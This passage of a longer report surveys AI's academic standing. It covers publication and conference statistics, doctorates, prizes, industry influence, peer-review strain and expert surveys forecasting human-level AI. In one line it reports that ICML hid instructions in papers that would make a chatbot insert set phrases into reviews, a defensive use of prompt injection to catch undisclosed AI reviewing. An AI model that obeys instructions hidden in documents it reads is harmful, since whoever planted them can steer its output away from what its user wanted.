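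It still wouldn't settle whether scaling alone leads to AGI. AlphaProof relied on automatic checking, which is possible for proofs but not for most office work. Progress in mathematics also doesn't necessarily carry over to everyday use. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude for most of his own work.

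The meaning of "scaling" has also changed since Kaplan's study. In 2020 it meant training a larger network on more text. The systems of 2026 also learn by trial and error, use more computation for each answer and call other programs as tools. When one of them succeeds, supporters can credit scaling, because all of this takes a lot of computation, and sceptics can say that the new methods prove them right. A proper test of LeCun's claim about language models would require agreeing with him beforehand on which additions still count as scaling.

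## Publications, jobs and prizes since 2012

Computer-vision researchers took about two years to adopt neural networks after AlexNet's win in 2012. AI's share of computer-science publications doubled in about a decade, and AI researchers went on to win Nobel Prizes. Most of the available records cover AI as a whole, and none measures what academics think of AGI.

### Papers

The best-known count of AI publications is in the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It covers English-language publications in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work. A program identifies those about AI by comparing each title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computer-science topics. By this count, AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, when they made up 40.9% of all computer-science publications.

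The 2025 edition of the index gave shares of 21.6% for 2013 and 41.8% for 2023. The newest figure therefore looks like a slight fall, but revisions to the catalogue or the classifier could easily account for a one-point difference. Older editions aren't comparable. The 2023 edition counted almost 500,000 AI publications in 2021, and the next edition counted about 240,000 in 2022, because the Georgetown University centre that then supplied the data had changed its sources and method.

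The index also sorts AI publications by topic, and one publication can have several topics. In 2024 about 196,000 were about machine learning, 20,600 about knowledge-based systems and 11,500 about logic and reasoning. Symbolic AI, which includes the last two topics, has become a small part of the field.

### Conferences

The neural-network researchers' conference, NIPS, changed its abbreviation to NeurIPS in 2018. That year the main tickets sold out in under 12 minutes, so attendance understates how many people wanted to go. NeurIPS (2025) gives these figures:

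| Year | Attendance | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,676 | In person |
| 2016 | 5,231 | In person |
| 2019 | 13,000 | In person |
| 2020 | 22,823 | Online only |
| 2022 | 15,390 | New Orleans |
| 2024 | 19,756 | In person and online |
| 2025 | 26,382 | Registrations, including online |

The last figure is approximate, since the separate totals for the two sites and for online participants add up to about 27,300. Even so, attendance clearly grew faster before ChatGPT than after it, rising by about 34% a year from 2012 to 2019 and about 12% a year from 2019 to 2025. Researchers had been moving into the field in large numbers for a decade before ChatGPT made AI famous with the public.

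Submissions are a better measure of research activity than attendance, because writing a paper takes more effort than buying a ticket. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that main-track submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The conference accepted 24.5% of the 2025 papers, about the same proportion as before. The AAAI conference grew even more suddenly, from 12,957 papers considered for its main track in 2025 to 23,680 for 2026, and its acceptance rate fell from 23.4% to 17.6%.

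### Doctorates, posts and students

For more than 50 years the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, has surveyed departments that award PhDs. Its *Taulbee Survey 2025* has a break in its series. The association used to add up the figures from every department that replied, so totals could rise just because more departments replied. Response rates since 2004 have varied from 61% to 83%, according to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*. The new trends in doctoral education instead follow the same 63 departments from 2020 to 2025.

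Computer-science doctorates in those departments rose from 897 in 2020 to a record 1,351 in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. AI and machine learning were the largest specialty. In an earlier edition of the survey, they accounted for 28% of computing doctorates, according to Inside Higher Ed.

The number of doctorates responds slowly to change, since most of the 2025 graduates started around 2020. New doctoral enrolments in computer science fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025, although applications from abroad had nearly doubled since 2022. The group of departments that have long reported to the survey also had 6.6% fewer assistant professors and 5.4% fewer full professors than a year earlier, though departments expected to hire more. These figures cover all of computing, and the headline results don't separate AI posts from others, so AI posts may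 have grown while others shrank.

Undergraduates are also turning away from computer science. Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science* cites enrolment data from nearly all American universities. At four-year colleges, the number of students taking computer science fell by 8.1% in autumn 2025, the largest one-year drop for any major since at least 2020. Students may fear that AI will do the programming jobs they would have trained for. If so, enrolment is no longer a good measure of AI's standing, because more capable AI could reduce enrolment. The Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among several likely reasons for the fall in master's students.

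Some students are also choosing AI degrees instead. The Computing Research Association asked departments about these degrees for the first time in 2025. According to its *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs*, 18 of 135 departments ran or took part in a separate bachelor's degree in AI, and another 25 were planning one. Six of 136 had a separate doctorate. At most universities, AI is therefore still part of computer science, as it was when it entered the core curriculum in 1991.

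### AI in other disciplines

*Oil & Water?* (Duede et al., 2024) examined about 80 million publications in 20 fields from 1985 to 2022. The number that engaged with AI grew about thirteenfold over the period and rose in every field. Within each field, these papers also spread to a wider range of journals, which suggests that AI had moved beyond a few specialist outlets.

They then used a language model to represent each paper as a point, with papers of similar content close together. Within a discipline, the AI papers didn't mix well with the others, which is why the title compares them to oil and water. A geologist who publishes on AI may therefore be writing mainly for other people who use AI.

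The most recent figures are higher but were produced with a different method. According to the United Nations University, the AI Index found that AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025 and made up 5.8% to 8.8% of research output. AI has become common in the sciences but is still involved in only a small minority of papers.

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied how using AI affected scientists' careers. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, checked its classifications against experts' labels, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in natural sciences such as biology, chemistry and physics. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

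These are averages for scientists who chose to use AI, who probably differed from other scientists before they started using it. A large, well-funded laboratory, for example, is more likely to have both a machine-learning specialist and a long list of publications. The figures therefore don't show that learning to train neural networks would triple an ordinary chemist's output.

The same study found that AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22% less in AI research. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards problems that already have plenty of data. This would harm science even if every scientist gained, because nobody would collect data on the neglected problems. The narrowing is small, though, and the measure doesn't show whether the abandoned topics were worth studying.

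A biologist who uses a neural network to count cells accepts it as an instrument, but she doesn't need an opinion on whether AI is a science, let alone whether AGI is a sensible goal.

### Prizes

The Turing Award committee was slow to recognise deep learning. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun received the 2018 award, announced in March 2019, more than 30 years after Hinton's paper on back-propagation and over six years after AlexNet. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the 2024 award for reinforcement learning, which they had studied since around 1980. Only these two of the 13 awards from 2012 to 2024 were for AI, although AI accounted for up to two-fifths of computer-science papers in those years. Prizes are therefore weak evidence of when a field's standing rose, just as the lack of them was weak evidence about the AI winters.

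In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton and John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. A day later it gave half of the chemistry prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for AlphaFold, a neural-network system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. David Baker of the University of Washington received the other half for designing new proteins.

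The chemistry prize was easier to defend. Researchers had been trying to predict protein structures for 50 years, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins. Biologists were already using those predictions.

Physicists argued more about the physics prize. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, wrote that it was hard to see the work as a physics discovery and guessed that the Nobel had been "hit by AI hype". The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said that the research belonged to computer science and that physicists had lost a rare chance for public attention. Matt Strassler, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, replied that the research combined physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience, and so belonged to all four fields.

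The case for calling it physics rests on the mathematics. In Hopfield's network each unit *i* has a state *s*ᵢ of +1 or −1, and the whole network has an energy

*E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, summed over every pair of different units *i* and *j*, counted in both orders

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. Physicists use the same formula for atoms that act like tiny magnets and pull each other into or out of line. Hopfield's network can complete a damaged image by changing one unit at a time to lower its energy.

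Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski's Boltzmann machine added chance. It visits each state with a probability proportional to e^(−*E*/*T*), a law from thermal physics in which *E* is the state's energy and *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1, a state is about 2.7 times as likely as one whose energy is one unit higher. Training adjusts the connections until the likely states resemble the examples.

The work that won Hinton a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics did draw on physics, but engineers train today's language models by back-propagation, which owes little to the physics of magnets. Hinton has compared Boltzmann machines to an enzyme, because they helped researchers accept deep learning and were then no longer used in it. He also said that a Nobel Prize for computer science would have suited the work better, if one existed. The prize is good evidence that a committee of eminent scientists thought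 neural networks were important, but much weaker evidence that physicists regard them as physics.

Others objected to the choice of winners. Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out that Shun-ichi Amari had published a similar network in Japan in 1972, ten years before Hopfield.

### How much of the rise happened in universities?

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, published in *Science*, compared universities with companies on several measures:

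| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New North American AI PhDs who went into industry | 21% (2004) | About 70% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Ahmed and colleagues also found that industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. American government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research that year, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI. The corporate figure includes acquisitions and product development, so the gap in research spending is much smaller than it looks.

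More recent data from Stanford HAI show a similar pattern for models but not for papers. In 2025 companies produced 87 of 95 notable models, while universities produced one on their own and five with companies. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, partly for their performance, so the list favours organisations with the most computing power. But universities wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024, and companies wrote 11%. Companies contributed 19 of the year's 100 most cited AI publications in 2022 and six in 2024.

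Company laboratories have become more secretive about their best work, and the index counts papers they write with universities separately, so that fall doesn't necessarily mean their research got worse. Academics still write most of the literature but rarely build the systems that much of it is about.

The share of computing PhD graduates going into industry fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. These figures cover all computing fields, not only AI. Pay is an obvious attraction of industry. Fortune (2025) reported that PhD students lived on about $40,000 a year, while hedge funds could offer new graduates over $1 million.

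Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 153 AI professors who moved from American and Canadian universities to companies between 2004 and 2018, and another 68 who took company jobs but kept a part-time university role. Students at the universities they left went on to found fewer AI start-ups. The effect was clearest when the departing professor was tenured, worked on deep learning or came from a leading university. Losing a good teacher is a plausible explanation, though a department that was already in trouble might lose both its professors and its most ambitious students.

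Universities seem to have wanted AI researchers more than ever, but other employers wanted them too and could pay more. Researchers' choice to work outside universities is therefore weak evidence that AI's academic standing fell.

### Did companies narrow the field?

Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of AI research by analysing the text of preprints, which are papers posted online before review. They found that this variety had recently stopped growing. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic research and had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needed a lot of data and computation, and did less work on other methods, the social and ethical effects of AI, and uses such as health.

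This doesn't prove that companies caused the narrowing, since academics might have chosen deep learning because it worked, as computer-vision researchers did after 2012. Klinger and colleagues worry that researchers made this choice before properly exploring the alternatives. The earlier neglect of neural networks supports their concern, but nobody knows how much variety would be right.

Companies also supply much of the software and many of the models that academics use. Google released TensorFlow and Meta released PyTorch, the free software that most academics have used to train neural networks. Many companies publish their models' weights, so a university group can study or adapt a model it could never have afforded to train. For example, academics studying how a language model represents facts can look inside an open model, but can only send questions to a closed one.

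According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them. A researcher with only the weights can test what a model does, but has trouble finding out which part of its training made it do that. Universities can train smaller models themselves. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) showed that a language model with a billion parameters could be trained on four processors in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 processors for three days. The notable models of 2025 were often hundreds of times larger, though.

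### Peer review under strain

NeurIPS needed more than 20,000 reviewers for its main track in 2025. The chairs wrote that recruiting so many meant using less experienced people, and that even experienced reviewers struggled with subjects too new to have established experts. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then criticised the paper in private. The chairs also gave less weight to reviewers' bids for papers, because groups of authors had been colluding to review each other's work.

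It is harder to show that decisions have become worse. In 2014 the conference sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 26% of them. In 2021, with more than five times as many submissions, it repeated the experiment on 882 papers and the committees disagreed on 23%. Reviewing was already very inconsistent when the conference was small, and its growth up to 2021 didn't make reviewing more inconsistent. Submissions have more than doubled since then, and language models have made papers and reviews much easier to produce.

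Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, examined the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the company judged 21% of the reviews to be entirely machine-written and found signs of AI use in more than half. AI had written more than half the text in only 9% of the papers themselves.

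Pangram has a commercial interest in finding a problem. But it ran a similar test on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and labelled nearly all of them as human-written, so false alarms probably don't explain the result. The test is less informative about reviewers who wrote their own opinions and asked a chatbot to improve the English.

Conferences have responded mostly with penalties. In 2025 NeurIPS allowed its chairs to withhold reviews from authors who were late with their own reviewing. It also rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. ICLR threatened to reject papers where it had concrete evidence of undisclosed AI use. In 2026 ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers that would make a chatbot include particular phrases in its review. It rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had agreed not to use language models and then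 used them.

The strictest rule on writing applied to NeurIPS's track for position papers, which argue for an opinion instead of reporting new results. The 2026 rules required people to do most of the writing and allowed AI only for jobs such as copy-editing. NeurIPS (2026) used a detection program and announced that it would reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review. It asked for evidence that people had been substantially involved in writing another 123. These figures put the total at about 970 submissions, up from nearly 700 the year before. Some of that growth may have come from chatbots, and the same could be true of recent rises in submissions elsewhere.

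Volunteers are also hard to find. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 reviewers to help choose its 2026 workshops and recruited 353. The 2026 conference has three sites for the first time, with the main one in Sydney and satellites in Paris and Atlanta.

Some conference organisers have tried using AI in peer review. At ICLR 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which a language model pointed out vague or mistaken comments to reviewers before the authors saw them. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added an AI-written review to the human reviews of each paper, but the AI did not score papers or decide which to accept.

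## Surveys of when researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts lists 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI conducted between 1972 and 2023, and pollsters have run several more since. The longest series of comparable surveys began in 2016. In that series, the year by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023.

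### Small polls from 1972 to 2013

In a 1972 poll, Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when there would be a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Fewer than a third expected one by 1992, almost another third chose 2022, and the rest thought it would take longer.

AI Impacts lists no other survey until 2005, when William Bainbridge polled 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Their median date for a machine equivalent to the human brain was 2085, but few of them worked in AI. In 2006, organisers asked participants at AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The median answer was more than 50 years away.

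None of these pollsters asked for a probability. Someone who answers "2056" may mean that there is an even chance by 2056 or that they feel fairly sure by then, and those dates could be decades apart. Later pollsters mostly asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Among 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference, the median answers for a machine that passes the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075.

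In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put their question about machines that could do most human professions to four groups:

- people at two linked conferences on AGI and its effects (72 replies, a 65% response rate)
- people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43 replies, 49%)
- the 100 top AI researchers (29 replies, 29%)
- members of the Greek AI association (26 replies, 10%)

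The median 50% years fell between 2040 and 2050.

The economist Robin Hanson instead informally asked about ten experts how far their own corner of AI had moved towards human ability in the past 20 years. About half gave answers between 5% and 10%. At 10% every 20 years, reaching human ability would take 200 years. An advantage of this method is that it asks researchers about something they have seen. But the extrapolation assumes a steady pace, and an expert may know exactly what has improved in machine translation without being able to say what fraction of the way to human ability that is. Answers to similar questions in the 2016 survey by AI Impacts didn't appear to imply such long timelines, though nobody has analysed them carefully.

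### The AI Impacts series

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015. The combined forecast of the 352 people who replied (21%) gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 738 replied. Grace (2022) first reported that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059, but later publications give the year as 2060. In 2023 the group invited researchers who had published in any of six conferences and journals. The 2,778 who replied gave a 50% chance by 2047.

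The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results and describes the sample, but gives no date for HLMI. The date is available second-hand from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. According to its article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The article reports that respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The shift to an earlier date is at least consistent with the announcement, whose full title ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

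In 2019, between the first two AI Impacts surveys, the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 296 authors from the same two conferences. The survey defined human-level AI somewhat differently, and respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of it by 2059.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Milestone | Median date or 50% year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Not listed | Adult human-level intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
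| 2005 | 26 technology experts | Not listed | Machine equivalent to the brain | 2085 | 80 |
| 2006 | AI@50 participants | Not listed | Simulating all of human intelligence | After 2056 | Over 50 |
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Not listed | Passing the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | 10–65% | Most human professions | 2040–2050 | About 28–37 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning authors | 21% | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
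| 2019 | 296 machine-learning authors | 20% | Human-level AI, defined differently | 2059 | 40 |
| 2022 | 738 machine-learning authors | 17% | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | 15% | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI authors | 10% | HLMI | 2042 | 18 |

In these surveys, the expected date for human-level AI stayed close to 2060 from 2016 to 2022, so the expected wait shortened by about a year each year. After 2022 it shortened much faster. These results don't fit the common joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away.

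### How many answers become one date

A headline date such as 2047 comes from fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. AI Impacts uses gamma distributions, whose curves start at zero and climb towards 100%. Two numbers determine each curve, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points, and a program picks the curve that misses by least. Because every gamma curve climbs towards 100%, the method treats someone who thinks HLMI may be impossible as expecting it very late.

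The averaging can produce surprising dates. Imagine two researchers whose waiting times are exponential, which is the simplest kind of gamma distribution. The first gives an even chance within 10 years and the second an even chance within 90. Their probabilities that HLMI arrives within *t* years are

*F*₁(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/10) and *F*₂(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/90)

In other words, the first researcher's remaining doubt halves every 10 years and the second's halves every 90. The average of the two curves reaches one half when

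2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/90) = 1

which happens at about *t* = 25. By then the first researcher's probability is 82% and the second's is 18%. The midpoint of their two medians is 50 years, twice as long, and by that time the averaged curve has already reached 64%. With other answers the averaged curve can be later than the median, so this isn't a constant bias that a reader could subtract.

In the same example, the group's 50% point is more sensitive to the first researcher, who expects HLMI sooner. If the first researcher's median drops from 10 years to 5, the group's 50% point falls from 25 years to about 16. If the second researcher's median drops from 90 years to 45, the group's point falls only to about 19. So when a survey's 50% year moves earlier, the typical respondent may not have changed their mind by that much. Some of the change could come from people who already expected HLMI early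 and now expect it even earlier.

A single date also doesn't show how spread out the forecast is. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve reached a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027 and 50% by 2047, but not 90% until 2186.

### How the question changes the answer

Forecasts differ by far the most when surveys ask about occupations instead of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, reports a median answer of 100 years for full automation of labour and a combined estimate of 45 years for HLMI. In the 2022 survey, the year for a 50% chance of full automation was 2164, more than a century after the equivalent date for HLMI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised a similar gap in the 2023 results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

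However, the gap narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and, by Portfolio's figures, to 56 in 2024, when the forecast date for full automation was 2098. Some respondents may be thinking the questions through more carefully. A simpler explanation is that very distant dates can move earlier by more years than nearer ones can.

AI Impacts also varies how it asks for a date. In what it calls the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents get a probability, such as 50%, and supply the year. In the fixed-years framing, they get a year and supply the probability. A perfectly consistent person who names 2045 for a 50% chance would also say 50% when asked about 2045. In practice, answers in the fixed-years framing tend to imply later dates, perhaps because respondents take the years on the form as a reasonable range. AI Impacts assigns each respondent to one framing at random and combines both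 sets of answers in the final curve.

Framing effects distort estimates of the date more than estimates of the trend. If asking about years always makes people give later dates, it does so in both 2022 and 2023, and the difference between those surveys is still informative. The comparison is possible only because Grace's team has kept the questions nearly identical. The 2009 survey at the AGI conference and the 2016 survey of NIPS authors, for example, can't be compared this way, because the question was about the Turing test in 2009 and about HLMI in 2016.

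### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom's survey allows a fairer comparison of different audiences because all four groups answered the same question. The AGI conference group had a median of 2040, the philosophers and theorists 2048, and the Greek association 2050. The AGI group's earlier date may reflect people's general tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, but AGI researchers also knew more than most about attempts to build general systems. The ten-year gap between the AGI group and the Greek association is not very reliable, since the association had only 26 respondents.

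Experts sometimes expect human-level AI later than non-experts do. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and 548 non-experts when they expected it. The median answer was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the non-experts. The experts may have given later dates because they knew from their own work how hard the problem is.

Forecasts also vary with where researchers come from. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. No technical disagreement obviously explains such a large difference between people who publish at the same conferences. A change in the mix of respondents' nationalities could therefore shift the overall forecast even if no one changed their mind.

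Critics have focused on the people who don't reply. People who find the future of AI exciting or frightening seem more likely to spend 15 minutes on such a survey, so the respondents may not represent everyone invited. Suppose 15% of those invited answer and give an average 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, while the other 85% would have said 40%. The average for everyone invited would then be 41.5%, and it would reach 50% later than 2047.

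In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers this and several other complaints. She says a 15% response rate is normal for such a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but would have predicted about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4%. Grace's team pays respondents, usually $50, and sends repeated reminders. The invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people worried about risk. In 2022 she tried different logo combinations on the invitations and found no systematic effect on who replied.

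The team shows most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents so that it can ask more questions. Some readers noticed that only a few hundred people had answered a given question and wrongly concluded that most had skipped it. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Of those who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, so few left after seeing what it was about.

These answers deal well with the complaint about skipped questions, but only partly with the one about people who never opened the survey. In the strongest check that Grace describes, people who had thought little about the effects of machines smarter than humans gave the same median probability of human extinction as everyone else. She doesn't report the same check for dates. The most relevant evidence there is that researchers who did their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as others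 and expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make the 50% year earlier, the opposite of what most critics suspect.

The 2024 sample has another gap. Researchers at the leading AI companies see the newest systems first, but Portfolio says they are probably under-represented because their companies publish less than they used to at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

Grace agrees with critics that nobody has a reliable method for predicting human-level AI. Individual answers vary so widely that most of them must be very inaccurate. She defends the survey as a record of what informed people believe.

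### Did technical successes bring the dates forward?

The period from 2016 to 2022 is a good test of whether impressive results shorten timelines, because it included AlphaZero, GPT-3 and AlphaFold. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060, and the year for a 10% chance moved later, from 2025 to 2029. The 2019 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI found a 50% year of 2059, which makes it less likely that dates fell sharply after one success and then recovered.

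Grace described the 2022 result as a timeline that had become about eight years shorter in six years. The number of years remaining did fall from 45 to 37 on her first calculation, but six years of that drop came from the passage of time. An unchanged forecast of 2061 would have been 45 years away in 2016 and 39 years away in 2022.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that in 2016, 65% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, while 11% thought the opposite. A researcher can be pleased or even astonished by a new result and still have expected something like it by about then. A success should shorten a researcher's timeline only if it comes earlier than expected or removes an obstacle that the researcher had thought would take a long time to overcome.

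Researchers' forecasts moved earlier between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, which asked mostly the same questions 14 months apart. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Grace and colleagues report that the year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the year with a 50% chance of full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, but the year with a 90% chance moved from 2288 to 2186. Because the dates for both milestones moved earlier, a misunderstanding of one definition can't explain the result.

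Language models probably changed researchers' minds, as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio said they had changed theirs, but the survey can't prove it. In the same 14 months, Hinton and Bengio made their announcements, the pause letter appeared, and newspapers covered AI heavily. A researcher whose estimate moved from 2060 to 2047 might have been reacting to GPT-4 or to Hinton. The two surveys also reached different people. Four of the six venues in 2023 were new, and two of those, AAAI and IJCAI, cover a wider range of AI than NeurIPS and ICML do. Surveying the same people each time would have avoided this problem.

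The 2024 survey used the same six venues as the 2023 survey, so the choice of conferences is a less likely explanation for the further five-year fall in the HLMI forecast. However, the response rate dropped from 15% to 10%, and the 2024 survey may have included fewer of the less interested researchers. If those researchers also expected HLMI later, their absence explains part of the fall.

### Why there is no before-and-after for AlphaGo

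The first AI Impacts survey took place after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the 2061 figure already includes any effect the match had on researchers' expectations. Comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys therefore can't show that effect.

In the nearest earlier surveys, Müller and Bostrom's, groups gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2050, more than a decade earlier than the HLMI estimate made after AlphaGo. A better explanation than a shift in researchers' expectations is that HLMI is a much harder milestone than the one Müller and Bostrom asked about, and that AGI enthusiasts made up a large part of their sample.

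Surveys often differ by this much even without a famous match in between. In 2018 Ross Gruetzemacher surveyed 164 people at three AI conferences and got a median forecast of 2074. A year later the Centre for the Governance of AI got 2059, and hardly anyone would attribute the 15-year difference to an event in early 2019.

Measuring AlphaGo's effect on researchers' forecasts would have required surveying a random half of the NIPS authors in early January 2016, before DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, and the other half in late March. Nobody did this, presumably because nobody outside DeepMind knew the announcement was coming. By luck, AI Impacts had run a survey a few months before ChatGPT's release.

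### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a comparison group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. In a survey that began in April 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median probability that it will do so, in the judgement of most of the panel, is 80%. If one person held both views, their chance of AGI by 2050 would be

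0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%. That person's unconditional 50% year would therefore be later than 2050. Newspapers that put "2050" next to the 2042 from AI Impacts make the two groups look closer than they are.

The panel's definition of AGI requires a machine to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. This sets a high level of skill but leaves out the work of plumbers and surgeons, which HLMI includes. The panel's date is therefore surprising, because it is later than the researchers' date. One possible reason is that the panel's question mentions occupations, as the question about full automation does. An expert who pictures a top judge or head teacher may be more cautious than one who reads the words "every task".

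A poll from October 2026 gave much earlier dates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the technology site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The median answer is therefore between 2029 and 2031. However, "a wide range" of tasks is a far easier standard to meet than "every occupation", and 103 people who have contributed to any AI paper or preprint are a weak basis for conclusions about the field.

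People who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI may still expect it soon. In this poll, just over 52% of respondents thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% thought that it already existed or would arrive within five years. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% must hold both views and expect the breakthrough soon.

### Why laboratories give earlier dates

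Current and former employees of AI companies often give dates before 2030, as OpenAI president Greg Brockman did. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published an update in November 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites it by its title, which ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title includes no probability, and an intelligence explosion is a different event from HLMI, since it could begin with machines that are good at AI research but bad at physical tasks.

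Many forecasts from this side concern AI research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems already complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that they will be able to do months-long projects by mid-2028. Its examples are mostly programming and computer experiments, which require no physical work and allow AI systems to check much of their own work quickly.

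Different definitions therefore explain part of the gap between 2028 and 2050, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give some idea of how much. Its median expert expects AI to succeed at least 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and its median superforecaster expects this by 2028. The same groups gave 2050 and 2047 for AGI, meaning AI that can do every desk job better than nearly all professionals. Both groups therefore expect about 20 years between the two milestones.

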